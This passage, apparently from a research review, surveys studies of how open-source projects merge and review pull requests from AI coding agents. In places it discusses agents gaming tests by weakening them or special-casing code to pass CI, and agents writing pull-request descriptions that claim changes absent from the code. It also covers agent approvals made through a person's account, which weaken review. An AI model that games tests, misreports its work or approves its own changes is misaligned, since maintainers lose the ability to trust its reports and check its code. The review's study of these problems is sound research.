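METR's maintainers gave hypothetical verdicts on patches, but public GitHub records show projects' actual merge decisions. In most comparisons, projects merge a smaller share of AI pull requests than of human ones. The gap ranges from a few percentage points to about 40, though in some comparisons projects merge one agent's pull requests more often than human ones. When a project rejects an AI pull request, the record usually gives either no reason or a reason other than faulty code, such as the pull request being a duplicate.

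### How researchers identify AI pull requests

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 repositories, up to August 1, 2025. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from the 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark.

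The dataset identifies AI pull requests by the traces that agents leave. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) list the searches they used for the first release. Devin has its own account, so they searched for its name. For Codex, Copilot and Cursor, they looked for branch names that begin with the agent's name, such as "codex/". For Claude Code, they looked for the text "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

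These searches miss AI-written code that a developer submits without any such trace. This research counts a pull request as "human" if it has no visible sign of an agent, so some "human" pull requests surely contain AI code. That would make AI and human pull requests look more alike than they are.

### How often projects merge them

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most closely matched comparison. It compares 567 pull requests from early 2025 whose descriptions contained "Generated with Claude Code" with 567 unlabelled ones that the same developers submitted to the same 157 projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. The median time to merge was a little over an hour in both groups.

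Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of those from Claude Code and 58.5% of those from people had no commits after the first. The rest typically had two more. In the median revised pull request, the later commits changed 94% as many lines as the original submission for Claude Code and 121% as many for people. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Of the 214 Claude Code pull requests that changed before merging, 102 received a bug fix, or about one in five of all merged Claude Code pull requests. The commits don't show whether a reviewer or the developer who launched the agent found these bugs. Claude helped write some of the revisions in 41% of cases.

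Claude Code and human pull requests matched by developer and project still differ in the work they contain. In a sample of the merged ones, 40% of the Claude Code pull requests served several purposes, compared with 12% of the human ones, and far more of the Claude Code ones added or changed tests. Developers also chose which tasks to give to Claude.

Other studies find larger gaps, and one finds that an agent's pull requests are merged more often than people's. The table compares the merge rates in Li and colleagues' 2025 paper with those in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026).

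| Author | Share merged, Li and colleagues | Share merged, Nakashima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65.3% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 55.5% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 55.0% |
| People | 76.8% | 82.6% |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from pull requests that were still open. Li and colleagues counted these, almost 30% of Copilot's total, as not merged. Nakashima and colleagues left them out, and also used a later version of the dataset and included less popular projects.

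#### How the mix of agents changes the result

The overall AI merge rate depends on each agent's share of the pull requests. Codex wrote two-thirds of the AI pull requests that Nakashima and colleagues counted, and the overall AI rate was about 77%, below the human rate. In the first full release of AIDev, Codex wrote 90% of the AI pull requests. If each agent's merge rate stayed the same, that mix would give an overall AI rate of about 83%, slightly above the human rate.

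The mix of agents can also mislead researchers who compare AI pull requests with one another. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that for four of the five agents, pull requests were merged more often if a commit named a co-author, usually a person. When the agents are combined, human help looks harmful, with projects merging 53.8% of pull requests with a co-author and 79.8% of those without. This is because Codex had a high merge rate and almost never named a co-author.

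Even the within-agent figures were unreliable. Across all projects, Devin's pull requests with a co-author did 33.5 points better than those without one, but the difference was only 1.6 points when Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project.

One likely reason for the differences between agents is how much failed work becomes public. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot and the agent opens the pull request itself. Unsuccessful attempts therefore remain public. Of the 528 Copilot pull requests without a co-author, more than half were labeled as work in progress. A developer who runs Claude Code on a laptop can delete a bad attempt before anyone else sees it.

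Suppose an agent makes ten attempts and six are good. If the developer submits all ten and the project merges the good ones, the merge rate is 60%. If the developer first throws away three of the bad ones, the merge rate is 86%. The agent is no better in the second case, and someone still had to check all ten attempts, but researchers can't count the checks on the three that were thrown away.

#### How projects and tasks change it

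Projects also differ in who may merge. *Merged, Not Measured* compared fixes for slow code in five repositories, where almost all the AI pull requests came from Devin. Maintainers merged 41% of the AI fixes and 80% of the human ones. Once someone other than the author had approved a fix, the rates were 95% for AI and 96% for humans. Without such approval, 12% of the AI fixes were merged, compared with 61% of the human ones, which were mostly merged by their own authors. Part of the gap therefore exists because trusted colleagues can merge their own fixes and bot accounts usually can't.

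For other agents, the advantage may be reversed. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that repository owners or members launched at least 44% of the AI pull requests and wrote 28% of the human ones. Russo also found that rejection rates varied more between projects for AI pull requests than for human ones. Including a few projects that reject unusually many or few AI pull requests could therefore greatly change the result of a comparison.

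Merge rates also vary with the kind of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 84% of AI pull requests for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for making code faster. In the data behind Li and colleagues' 2025 paper, Codex and Claude Code both had higher merge rates than people for documentation, which made up 21% of Codex's work and 8% of people's. Codex's larger share of documentation explains only a little of its lead, because projects also merged more than 80% of its bug fixes and new features.

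### Why projects turn them down

Three research teams read samples of rejected AI pull requests from AIDev and sorted them by reason. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 across the five agents, 38 of which were no longer on GitHub. Two people created the categories as they read, discussed their disagreements over the first 100 until they largely agreed, then divided the other 500 between them.

Nakashima and colleagues took 109 rejected pull requests from each agent and 109 from people. Two annotators read the discussion of each one. They started with the categories Watanabe and colleagues had used for Claude Code and added new ones when none fit.

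*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. It used three broad categories: failures by the agent, reasons related to the project's workflow, and unknown.

| Reason | Ehsani and colleagues, 600 | Nakashima and colleagues, 545 by AI | Peralta and colleagues, 353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody engaged with it, or nobody gave a reason | 38% | 69% | 33% |
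| Duplicate, or another solution replaced it | 24% | 9% | Part of the 31% for workflow |
| Failing CI or tests | 17% | No category | Part of the 36% for agent failures |
| Incorrect, incomplete or harmful code | 6% | 1% | Part of the 36% for agent failures |

The remaining reasons for rejection include unwanted features, experiments that nobody meant to merge and changes too large to review. Some reasons are specific to one product. Devin, for example, closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, and nearly a third of its rejected pull requests in the sample by Nakashima and colleagues had become inactive.

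Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections greatly overstate how often agents fail, since only 36% of the rejected pull requests they studied showed a clear agent failure. That conclusion depends on why the third with no known reason were rejected. Agent failures made up 53% of the rejections with a known reason, and they would make up 69% of all rejections if every unexplained case were also a failure. The data suggest that a rejection is poor evidence of bad code, but they don't show that bad code is a minor cause of rejection.

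Some evidence suggests that AI pull requests rejected without explanation may contain faulty code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes a study by Hindi and colleagues which found that functional failures were the main problem among rejected AI pull requests with review comments. Most rejected AI pull requests had no comments on specific lines. However, rejections without a stated reason are also common for human pull requests, at 62% in a study by Nakashima and colleagues. In that study, bugs or broken compatibility accounted for about 1% of rejections among both human and AI pull requests.

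Bug fixes seem to fail for more technical reasons. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, spent about 100 hours sorting 326 unmerged fixes into 12 reasons. The most common were failing tests and another pull request that had already solved the problem, according to a summary by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*

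#### No category for gamed tests

The three schemes in the table and the one by Watanabe and colleagues all lack a category for altered tests or special-cased code. A rejection of patch (a) or (b) to `parse_duration` would probably have been classified as "incorrect implementation". Ehsani and colleagues used that category for a reviewer's complaint that an agent's changes to a billing test file were "entirely wrong". It is unclear from the comment whether the agent had weakened the test or misunderstood it.

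The lack of a category for gaming is weak evidence that reviewers seldom mention it. These researchers added categories for patterns they found, including some that applied to a single pull request, so they would probably have noticed if reviewers had often complained about gaming. In the sample by Ehsani and colleagues, at most 34 pull requests fell under incorrect or incomplete code. But successful gaming passes CI, so it would rarely appear among the failing checks. If the reviewer also missed it, the project may have merged the change, and it wouldn't be in a sample of rejections.

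### Whether descriptions match the code

A reviewer who can't ask the agent to explain its code depends more on the pull request description. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, measured features such as headings, lists and polite phrases in all 33,596 descriptions. Codex used the most headings and lists, and its pull requests were also the quickest to finish.

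That association is weak evidence about whether headings help, because the researchers compared whole agents, which also differ in their tasks, users and size of change. The median Codex pull request was merged or closed after 0.02 hours (just over a minute), while Copilot's took 13 hours. Headings could hardly have saved a reader much time in that minute. Many developers had probably decided to merge before they opened the pull request. Negative comments didn't determine the outcome either, since Cursor drew the largest share of them and still had the second-highest merge rate.

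A wrong description is a bigger problem than an untidy one. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) checked 23,247 AI pull requests with a score,

*s* = 0.3·*a* + 0.4·*b* + 0.3·*c*

where *a* reflects whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, *b* whether the change includes the kinds of file that the description mentions, and *c* whether the wording suits the type of task. They flagged a description as seriously inconsistent if its score was below 0.61.

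The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as having misleading descriptions. The researchers also read 600 descriptions themselves. Judged against that reading, 74% of the descriptions the score flagged were misleading, and it found 55% of all the misleading ones. If those rates held for every pull request, about 2.4% would have misleading descriptions. They may not hold, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores rather than at random.

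Of 432 descriptions that were at least partly inaccurate, 45% claimed changes that weren't in the code, 22% left out important changes, and 19% contained only generic or unfinished text. Projects merged 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the rest.

Copilot accounts for much of this, as it wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and projects merged only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that many of these descriptions were plans the agent never carried out. A reviewer can dismiss an empty pull request in seconds. The gap in merge rates was smaller for Codex, at 63% for flagged pull requests and 87% for the others.

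Merged pull requests with flagged descriptions took 56 hours on average, compared with 16 for the rest. The researchers describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request, but it is mostly waiting time rather than anyone's work.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It used language models to compare the meaning of each pull request's description with its diff, and the average similarity was 0.94 for AI pull requests and 0.93 for human ones. However, Gong and colleagues tried a similar method and found that only 8% of the descriptions it flagged as misleading actually were.

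Neither kind of measure tests whether the code behaves as described. Suppose patch (b) came with the description "Fix parsing of durations that contain hours and minutes". The description would score well because it is about the right length, mentions the right function and suits a bug fix, but it would be false for every input except "1h30m".

### What happens after the merge

A merge rate counts a pull request that needed no work the same as one that a reviewer had to finish. Peralta and colleagues looked at 364 merged AI pull requests and found that the agent had revised its work after feedback in 7.7% of them, and reviewers had added their own commits in another 7.7%. Rejected pull requests also vary in how much effort they take. Microsoft's dotnet/aspire project closed one Copilot pull request unmerged after a long discussion, several commits and repeated CI runs, but it counts the same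 as an obvious duplicate that might take a minute to close.

Merged code can also be wrong. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether merged AI pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars needed repair within 30 days. For 22.9% of them, a later bug fix touched at least one of the same files, but many of those fixes were unrelated to the original change. They then used a language model, checked against human judgments, to remove the unrelated fixes, which lowered the share to 4.5%.

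Over the period with both kinds of data, 3.7% of merged AI pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were about 1.6 times as high for AI pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the difference is probably real but could be small. The same agent also wrote the fix in 70% of cases, but this doesn't show how long people spent finding the bug.

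*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports how often developers reverted merged pull requests, meaning that they undid the change altogether. Within 90 days of merging, developers had reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of those by people. The other three agents' rates were close to the human rate.

These figures are less reliable than the ones on follow-up fixes. Kraishan looked for commits that touched the file the pull request had changed most and whose messages mentioned a revert, so a revert of somebody else's change to that file could count too. The human pull requests also came from only 810 repositories, while many of Codex's came from other repositories.

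The two studies rank the agents differently. Codex had the lowest revert rate but the highest rate of follow-up fixes among the five agents, at 5.5%, compared with 3.7% for Devin. Developers may repair small Codex changes and undo larger Devin ones, or the revert count may mostly measure how often a file is changed. Either way, neither ranking alone is a good basis for choosing an agent.

Both studies count only problems that somebody noticed. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 merged AI bug fixes in Python projects, before and after each merge. Most of the new problems were poor coding practices, and actual bugs were rarer but often severe. Agents whose code had more problems had mostly just written larger changes. Such a checker looks for known bad patterns, so it would be unlikely to catch a special case like patch (b), which is valid code. That fault could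 stay in a project for years if nobody entered a duration such as "2h15m".

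## How closely AI pull requests are reviewed

When a merged change is wrong, a reviewer may have missed the fault, or nobody may have looked for it. By early 2026, projects merged AI pull requests without human review about as rarely as they did pull requests written by people, but the only reviewer of an AI pull request was often the person who had launched the agent. People who review many AI pull requests come to approve more of them and comment less. It is unclear whether these reviewers have become careless or the code has improved, and GitHub's records don't show how long anyone spent checking.

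### How many get a human review

Besides analysing practitioners' posts, Agarwal and colleagues collected the pull request histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. Each had at least ten stars and had received both AI and human pull requests in 2025. The researchers identified AI pull requests from branch names, account names and details of the first commit.

In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of AI pull requests without a human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. Over the same months, the share of repositories that merged all their AI pull requests unreviewed fell from 34% to 13%.

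Part of the fall may come from a change in the mix of agents. Codex, whose pull requests were merged almost instantly, dominated the AIDev data from mid-2025. If Codex's share shrank later, the overall rate of unreviewed merges would have dropped even if no project had become more careful. Unreviewed merges were concentrated in a minority of projects. In the typical repository, the unreviewed share was close to zero for both AI and human pull requests in every month.

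Projects that merged pull requests without review skipped it for 69% of AI pull requests that dealt with tests, 41% of those that reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human pull requests ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues think projects were judging which changes were risky. It makes sense to treat a change that only adds tests as low-risk, but patch (a) to `parse_duration` also touched only a test file, so it could have ended up in the group that people reviewed least.

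### Does the person who launched the agent count as a reviewer?

The table shows who reviewed merged pull requests. The figures are averages across projects for the whole period, which is why the share with no human review is higher than the 12% for February 2026.

| People who took part in the review | AI pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
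| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether AI pull requests get less independent review than human ones depends on who counts as the author of an AI pull request. If it is the person who launched the agent, someone independent looked at 25.4% of AI pull requests, compared with 48.0% of human ones. If it is the agent, the person who launched it counts as an independent reviewer, and the AI figure rises to 65.5%, higher than the human one. Agarwal and colleagues consider both ways of counting defensible, which is partly why they turned to building a causal theory.

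Which count is better depends on what the review is for. Someone who asks an agent for code and then reads it is checking work they didn't write, and may well catch a slip like the one in patch (c). But if they misunderstood what the project needed when they wrote the request, they are likely to approve code with the same misunderstanding. If they are the only person who reads the code, no colleague learns how it works, so the first count is clearly the right one when the purpose of review is to spread knowledge.

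*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) used the stricter count, formal review by someone other than the author, for public repositories in AI research and development. About 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use were reviewed this way, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with AI use. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", a separate group of heavy agent users. However, this group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents don't account for the whole difference.

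### Who comments, and about what

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 AI pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same repositories. People took part in the discussion of about 30% of the AI pull requests and 31% of the human ones. For the pull requests they discussed, the paper's counts work out at an average of 1.4 human review comments per AI pull request and 2.4 per human one. These averages include remarks that say little about the code, such as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

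Much of the difference comes from people giving agents instructions. Instructions such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure" made up 26% of human comments on AI pull requests, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. People can still read the code carefully before giving an instruction. For example, someone who tells Copilot to handle "45m" must have noticed that the code doesn't.

Duma and colleagues also looked at all 33,596 AI pull requests in AIDev's more popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI tools, and 16% involved a person. Among the 12,975 with a review, people and AI tools both took part in 31.1%. (The paper's text gives 40.34% for this group, but its count of 4,034 pull requests matches the 31.1% in its table.)

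Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no review comments, so their 61% may include some that a maintainer read and silently approved. Their data also end in mid-2025 and include pull requests that were never merged, so the figure doesn't conflict with the later rates in Agarwal and colleagues' analysis.

#### Longer discussions

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 discussions attached to particular blocks of code in 300 projects. Discussions started by a person averaged 1.76 comments when a human wrote the code and about 1.97 (11.8% more) when an agent did. The count includes the agent's own replies, so it doesn't show that people had to write more.

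Some of the longer discussions wasted people's time. In one 16-turn discussion, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said that it couldn't create pull requests, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering.

Zhong and colleagues found that, after the first round of human comments, 47.6% of discussions about human code had ended with a related change to the code, compared with 17.5% for AI code. This gap doesn't show that agents ignore most feedback. It arose mostly because about two-thirds of the discussions about AI code were still going at that point, while almost all of those about human code had finished. Roughly half of the finished AI discussions had led to a change, much as for human code. Further rounds of comments were less productive.

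Reviewers also asked agents fewer questions. Attempts to understand the change made up 31% of people's opening comments on human code and 17% on AI code. Reviewers more often just told the agent what to change. They may have already understood the code, or seen little point in asking an agent for its reasons.

#### What the comments are about

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on AI pull requests into 12 themes. The largest theme, at 38.5%, was how the code works and how it implements the feature. Simplifying or restructuring code came next at 14%, followed by documentation at 11.4% and style at 10.3%. Another 10% of comments were about undoing a change, such as restoring a file the agent shouldn't have changed. Only about 5% were about tests, and that theme doesn't separate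 weakened tests from missing ones.

These shares are rough. The model's labels matched a human annotator's on 79% of a sample, and some of the comments came from automated reviewers. Without a comparison to human pull requests, the results also don't show which complaints are specific to AI code. Comments about tests were slightly more common on rejected pull requests than on merged ones (6.5% against 5.4%), while comments about documentation and style were more common on merged ones. Reviewers may be more willing to discuss wording and layout once they believe the code works.

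A comment may also depend on code that the diff doesn't show. Farrag searched 92,042 human comments on AI pull requests for names of existing files, functions and other items outside the change, and found them in 6.5%. The search missed many, so the true share is probably nearer 9%. One comment said only "Use rootedParentOf util function", which pointed the agent to a function in a file it hadn't touched.

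Such comments were more common in larger repositories, for both AI and human pull requests. Farrag suspected the increase would be steeper for agents, because they see only part of a large project, but found no robust evidence of this. Judging by the comments, needing to know the rest of the project seems to add work to reviewing in general.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025 by 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten AI pull requests. They split each person's reviews into an early and a late period, and also sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience with AI pull requests.

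| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change, early and late periods | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median time from opening to review, early and late periods | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Comments on specific lines per review, first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose for 52% of the reviewers and fell for 28%. The overall rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth, but the 6.7-point rise in the table is safer to rely on because it comes from comparing each reviewer's later reviews with their own earlier ones.

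Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. After approving many sound changes, a reviewer may begin to approve changes by habit. As evidence, they note that comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and that reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut back more on comments.

The drop in comments fits justified trust about as well as it fits habituation, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to change. If agents' code had improved, approvals would have risen and comments fallen even if reviewers had still read every line. The reviewers who saw the most improvement would also have shown the largest changes in both.

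The reviewers' trust may be justified, since all four main agents in the data received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues tried to rule out some other explanations. The median size of the pull requests hardly changed, and a reviewer's number of past reviews predicted approval better than the date did. But reviewers gain experience over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experience can also lead to better code. Someone who has worked with an agent for months may give it more suitable tasks and clearer instructions, and then have good reason to approve more of the results.

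A growing backlog could explain the longer waits, but it is unlikely to explain the rise in AI pull request approvals on its own. If reviewers with long queues were rushing, pull requests that waited longer should have been approved more often, but Yu and colleagues found almost no such relationship. Overloaded reviewers would presumably rush through human pull requests too. Yet in the same repositories, the approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for AI ones rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This comparison doesn't follow the same individuals.

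Yu and colleagues had no measure of the approved code's quality, so they could not distinguish habituation from trust. One way to tell would be to check whether changes that people approved late in their experience needed more bug fixes than those they approved early on. If the rate of fixes stayed the same or fell, the extra trust would look reasonable.

These results don't necessarily contradict Agarwal and colleagues' finding that projects now review a larger share of their AI pull requests, because a project can do that while giving each one less attention. Yu and colleagues looked only at pull requests that somebody reviewed, and their data end in mid-2025, before most of the increase in the share reviewed.

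### Automated reviewers

AI tools started 56% of the review discussions that Zhong and colleagues examined, although the researchers had chosen projects that used such tools heavily. About 86% of the AI-started discussions got no reply. Authors adopted 56.5% of people's suggestions for specific replacement code, compared with 16.6% of AI tools' suggestions. So for every AI suggestion that an author adopted, there were about five others that somebody had to read and reject, or that were ignored even though some may have been right.

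Pull requests with only automated reviewers are also merged less often. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at AI pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 where only automated tools had commented, and 68.4% of the 1,176 where only people had. Excluding pull requests that were still open, the rates were 56% and 76%.

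The paper attributes part of this gap to noise in the automated comments. It searched the comments on 98 closed, unmerged pull requests for words linked to serious problems, such as crashes and security flaws. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained such words. But the paper did no similar check on the merged pull requests, whose automated comments may have been just as noisy. A simpler explanation is that people comment on changes they might want. An automated tool will still comment on a pull request that doesn't interest the maintainer, who will later close it without commenting.

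*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) divided 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects into periods before and after each project began using AI reviewers. According to a summary in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), projects sometimes made decisions faster when agents took part in reviews, but the reviews were no better.

Vendors describe the same change more favourably. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Qodo, a review tool vendor, says that 80% of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is switched on. That could mean the tool has saved people work, or that fewer people are checking.

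### Company figures on review time

Public repositories may not be typical of companies, where colleagues are paid to review one another's work. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites company data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data first showed review time up by 91% and, by May 2026, up by 441%. The later figure comes from a panel of 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, presented Faros data alongside its own 2025 survey, in which most developers felt that AI had made them more productive.

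These data come from a vendor, Faros, which benefits if companies decide they need to measure their reviews. The 441% increase can't plausibly be working time, because a developer who used to review for eight hours a week would now review for 43. Most of it is probably waiting rather than checking, though waiting can be a serious problem for a team. The figure also doesn't show how much of the delay AI caused, since teams that adopted AI may have changed in other ways.

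### Why times, comments and approvals are poor measures of checking

The time a pull request waits for approval or merging can be a poor measure of how much review it got. Suppose a pull request arrives at six in the evening and a colleague approves it at nine the next morning after reading it for ten minutes. GitHub records a wait of 15 hours. Another developer spends an hour checking an agent's work on a laptop, then opens a pull request and merges it a minute later. The first pull request waited 900 times as long as the second but got a sixth as much review time.

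*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes what such records leave out at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through a personal GitHub account. The median time from opening to merging a pull request rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the company began to enforce approvals. Over the same period, the company also started merging changes one at a time and worked through a backlog, so the increase is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

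Comments can make a review look more or less thorough than it was. A reviewer can read the code without commenting, and a comment like "Use rootedParentOf util function" might come from memory or from a long search. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of at least 459 characters. The engineer told Manji that AI agents draft such reviews, and that the engineer checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. So a long, detailed review may take a person only a few minutes, and the reviewer could miss whatever the agents missed.

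An approval may not mean that a person checked the code. From October 3, 2026, every change to Bashi AI's main code, apart from automated dependency updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of these 263 merges, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which.

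Other approvals took a person almost no time. When someone edits a pull request after its approval, GitHub can cancel the approval and require a new one. At Bashi AI this happened 106 times, and in 29 cases the edit only brought in recent changes from the main code. One engineer said that re-approving an unchanged diff was "close to zero effort", but a re-approval counts the same as a first approval. The same engineer also approved two changes on condition that somebody fixed a misleading figure. GitHub treated these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

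Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. In one case, an agent's pull request had passed CI, but the engineer ran its new test five times locally and it failed three times. The author fixed the test before the merge. The pull request's history doesn't show how long those runs took.

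## What reviewers say in surveys and online discussion

GitHub's records rarely show what a reviewer checked or why, but reviewers can explain this in surveys. In recent surveys, most reviewers say they trust AI pull requests less than human ones and check them differently. Many also say the difference shrinks when a person understands the code and takes responsibility for it. Nobody timed these reviewers, so their answers are better evidence of how people review than of how long reviews take.

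### A survey of 239 reviewers

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and reported the answers in two papers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough*. They counted a pull request as AI-written if the reviewer believed an AI had written most of it. About 78% of participants had reviewed at least ten such pull requests, and about half had reviewed more than 40. The researchers found nearly 3,900 developers' email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, but they received only 261 responses and discarded 22 of them. Reviewers with strong opinions about AI code may have been more likely to reply.

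Most participants (77.8%) said they had more pull requests to review since AI ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. About a quarter said low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers were a major problem.

The researchers also asked what people had started or stopped doing. Of the 200 substantive answers, 62.5% described active validation, such as running the code, inspecting the tests or trying edge cases. Almost as many (59.5%) described asking why the change was needed, which parts an AI had written, or who would maintain it. One reviewer used to glance over new tests but now reads them closely, because AI-written tests can use invented data or check something that is always true.

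This doesn't necessarily mean that people do more checks. Participants picked about three ways to check code with complicated logic, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but they picked different ones. For human code, 71% would ask for clarification and 52% would run or inspect tests, compared with 50% and 65% for AI code. About 21% would rewrite part of an AI's logic to check it, and 11% would do so for a person's. A reviewer might ask a colleague who wrote patch (c) to `parse_duration` what happens to "45m", but try it themselves if an agent wrote the patch.

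Participants also ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. Running the code ranked higher for AI pull requests, and reading the description ranked lower. These rankings can't show whether AI pull requests take longer to review overall, because a ten-minute review and an hour-long one could have the same order.

Passing tests seems to matter more for getting an AI pull request reviewed than for getting it approved. Two-thirds of Rahman and colleagues' participants wanted CI or the tests to pass before they would start reviewing one. When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked enough, 41% chose tests of the risky behaviour for human code, compared with 24% for AI code. For AI code, 55% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. If they ran out of time with one part still uncertain, 44% would block an AI pull request and 19% would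 block a human one.

### Accepting a change that passes CI

Rahman and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation, assuming CI had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
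| Added tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring said to preserve behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. This makes sense because refactored code must behave as it did before on every input, including those the tests leave out. The gap is small for security code, mainly because few people would accept either version without an explanation.

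Most participants would still accept AI-written tests without asking about them, although such tests can protect a bug.

#### Why the gaps may be too large

The researchers call these gaps upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship. Everyone rated human-written changes first, so when they rated AI-written ones, they could see that the survey was comparing the two and may have exaggerated the difference. The wording of the AI version also put more emphasis on explanation by a human, which may have prompted people to want one.

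Both problems probably widened the gaps, though someone who wanted to appear consistent might have given AI code the same rating they had just given human code. Asking half the participants about AI first would have shown how much the order mattered. The differences between kinds of change are more reliable than the size of any one gap. The order and wording were the same throughout, so they are unlikely to explain why the gap was 33 points for refactoring but only 13 for cleanup.

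### When a person vouches for the code

A sizeable minority don't treat AI code more strictly. In the same survey, 24% of participants initially trusted AI and human pull requests equally, and 11% trusted the AI ones more. When Rahman and colleagues asked how much evidence participants needed for approval, 28% said about the same for both and 11% said less for AI.

Many of the others said it depended on who submitted the code. Of 195 substantive answers about how AI had changed communication in reviews, about a quarter described little difference, or an improvement, when a trusted person took responsibility and supplied enough context. One participant said that experienced developers' AI-assisted pull requests are sometimes very well prepared, which makes discussion efficient. Another saw no reason for a separate standard, since a human submits every pull request at their workplace and is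 responsible for it whether or not AI was used.

A separate question asked how the effort behind a pull request affected the reviewer's effort. In 61% of the 128 usable answers, participants said AI use was acceptable if the submitter understood the change and could explain and check it. Many projects have similar rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes one project that welcomes AI-written code only if the submitter understands it.

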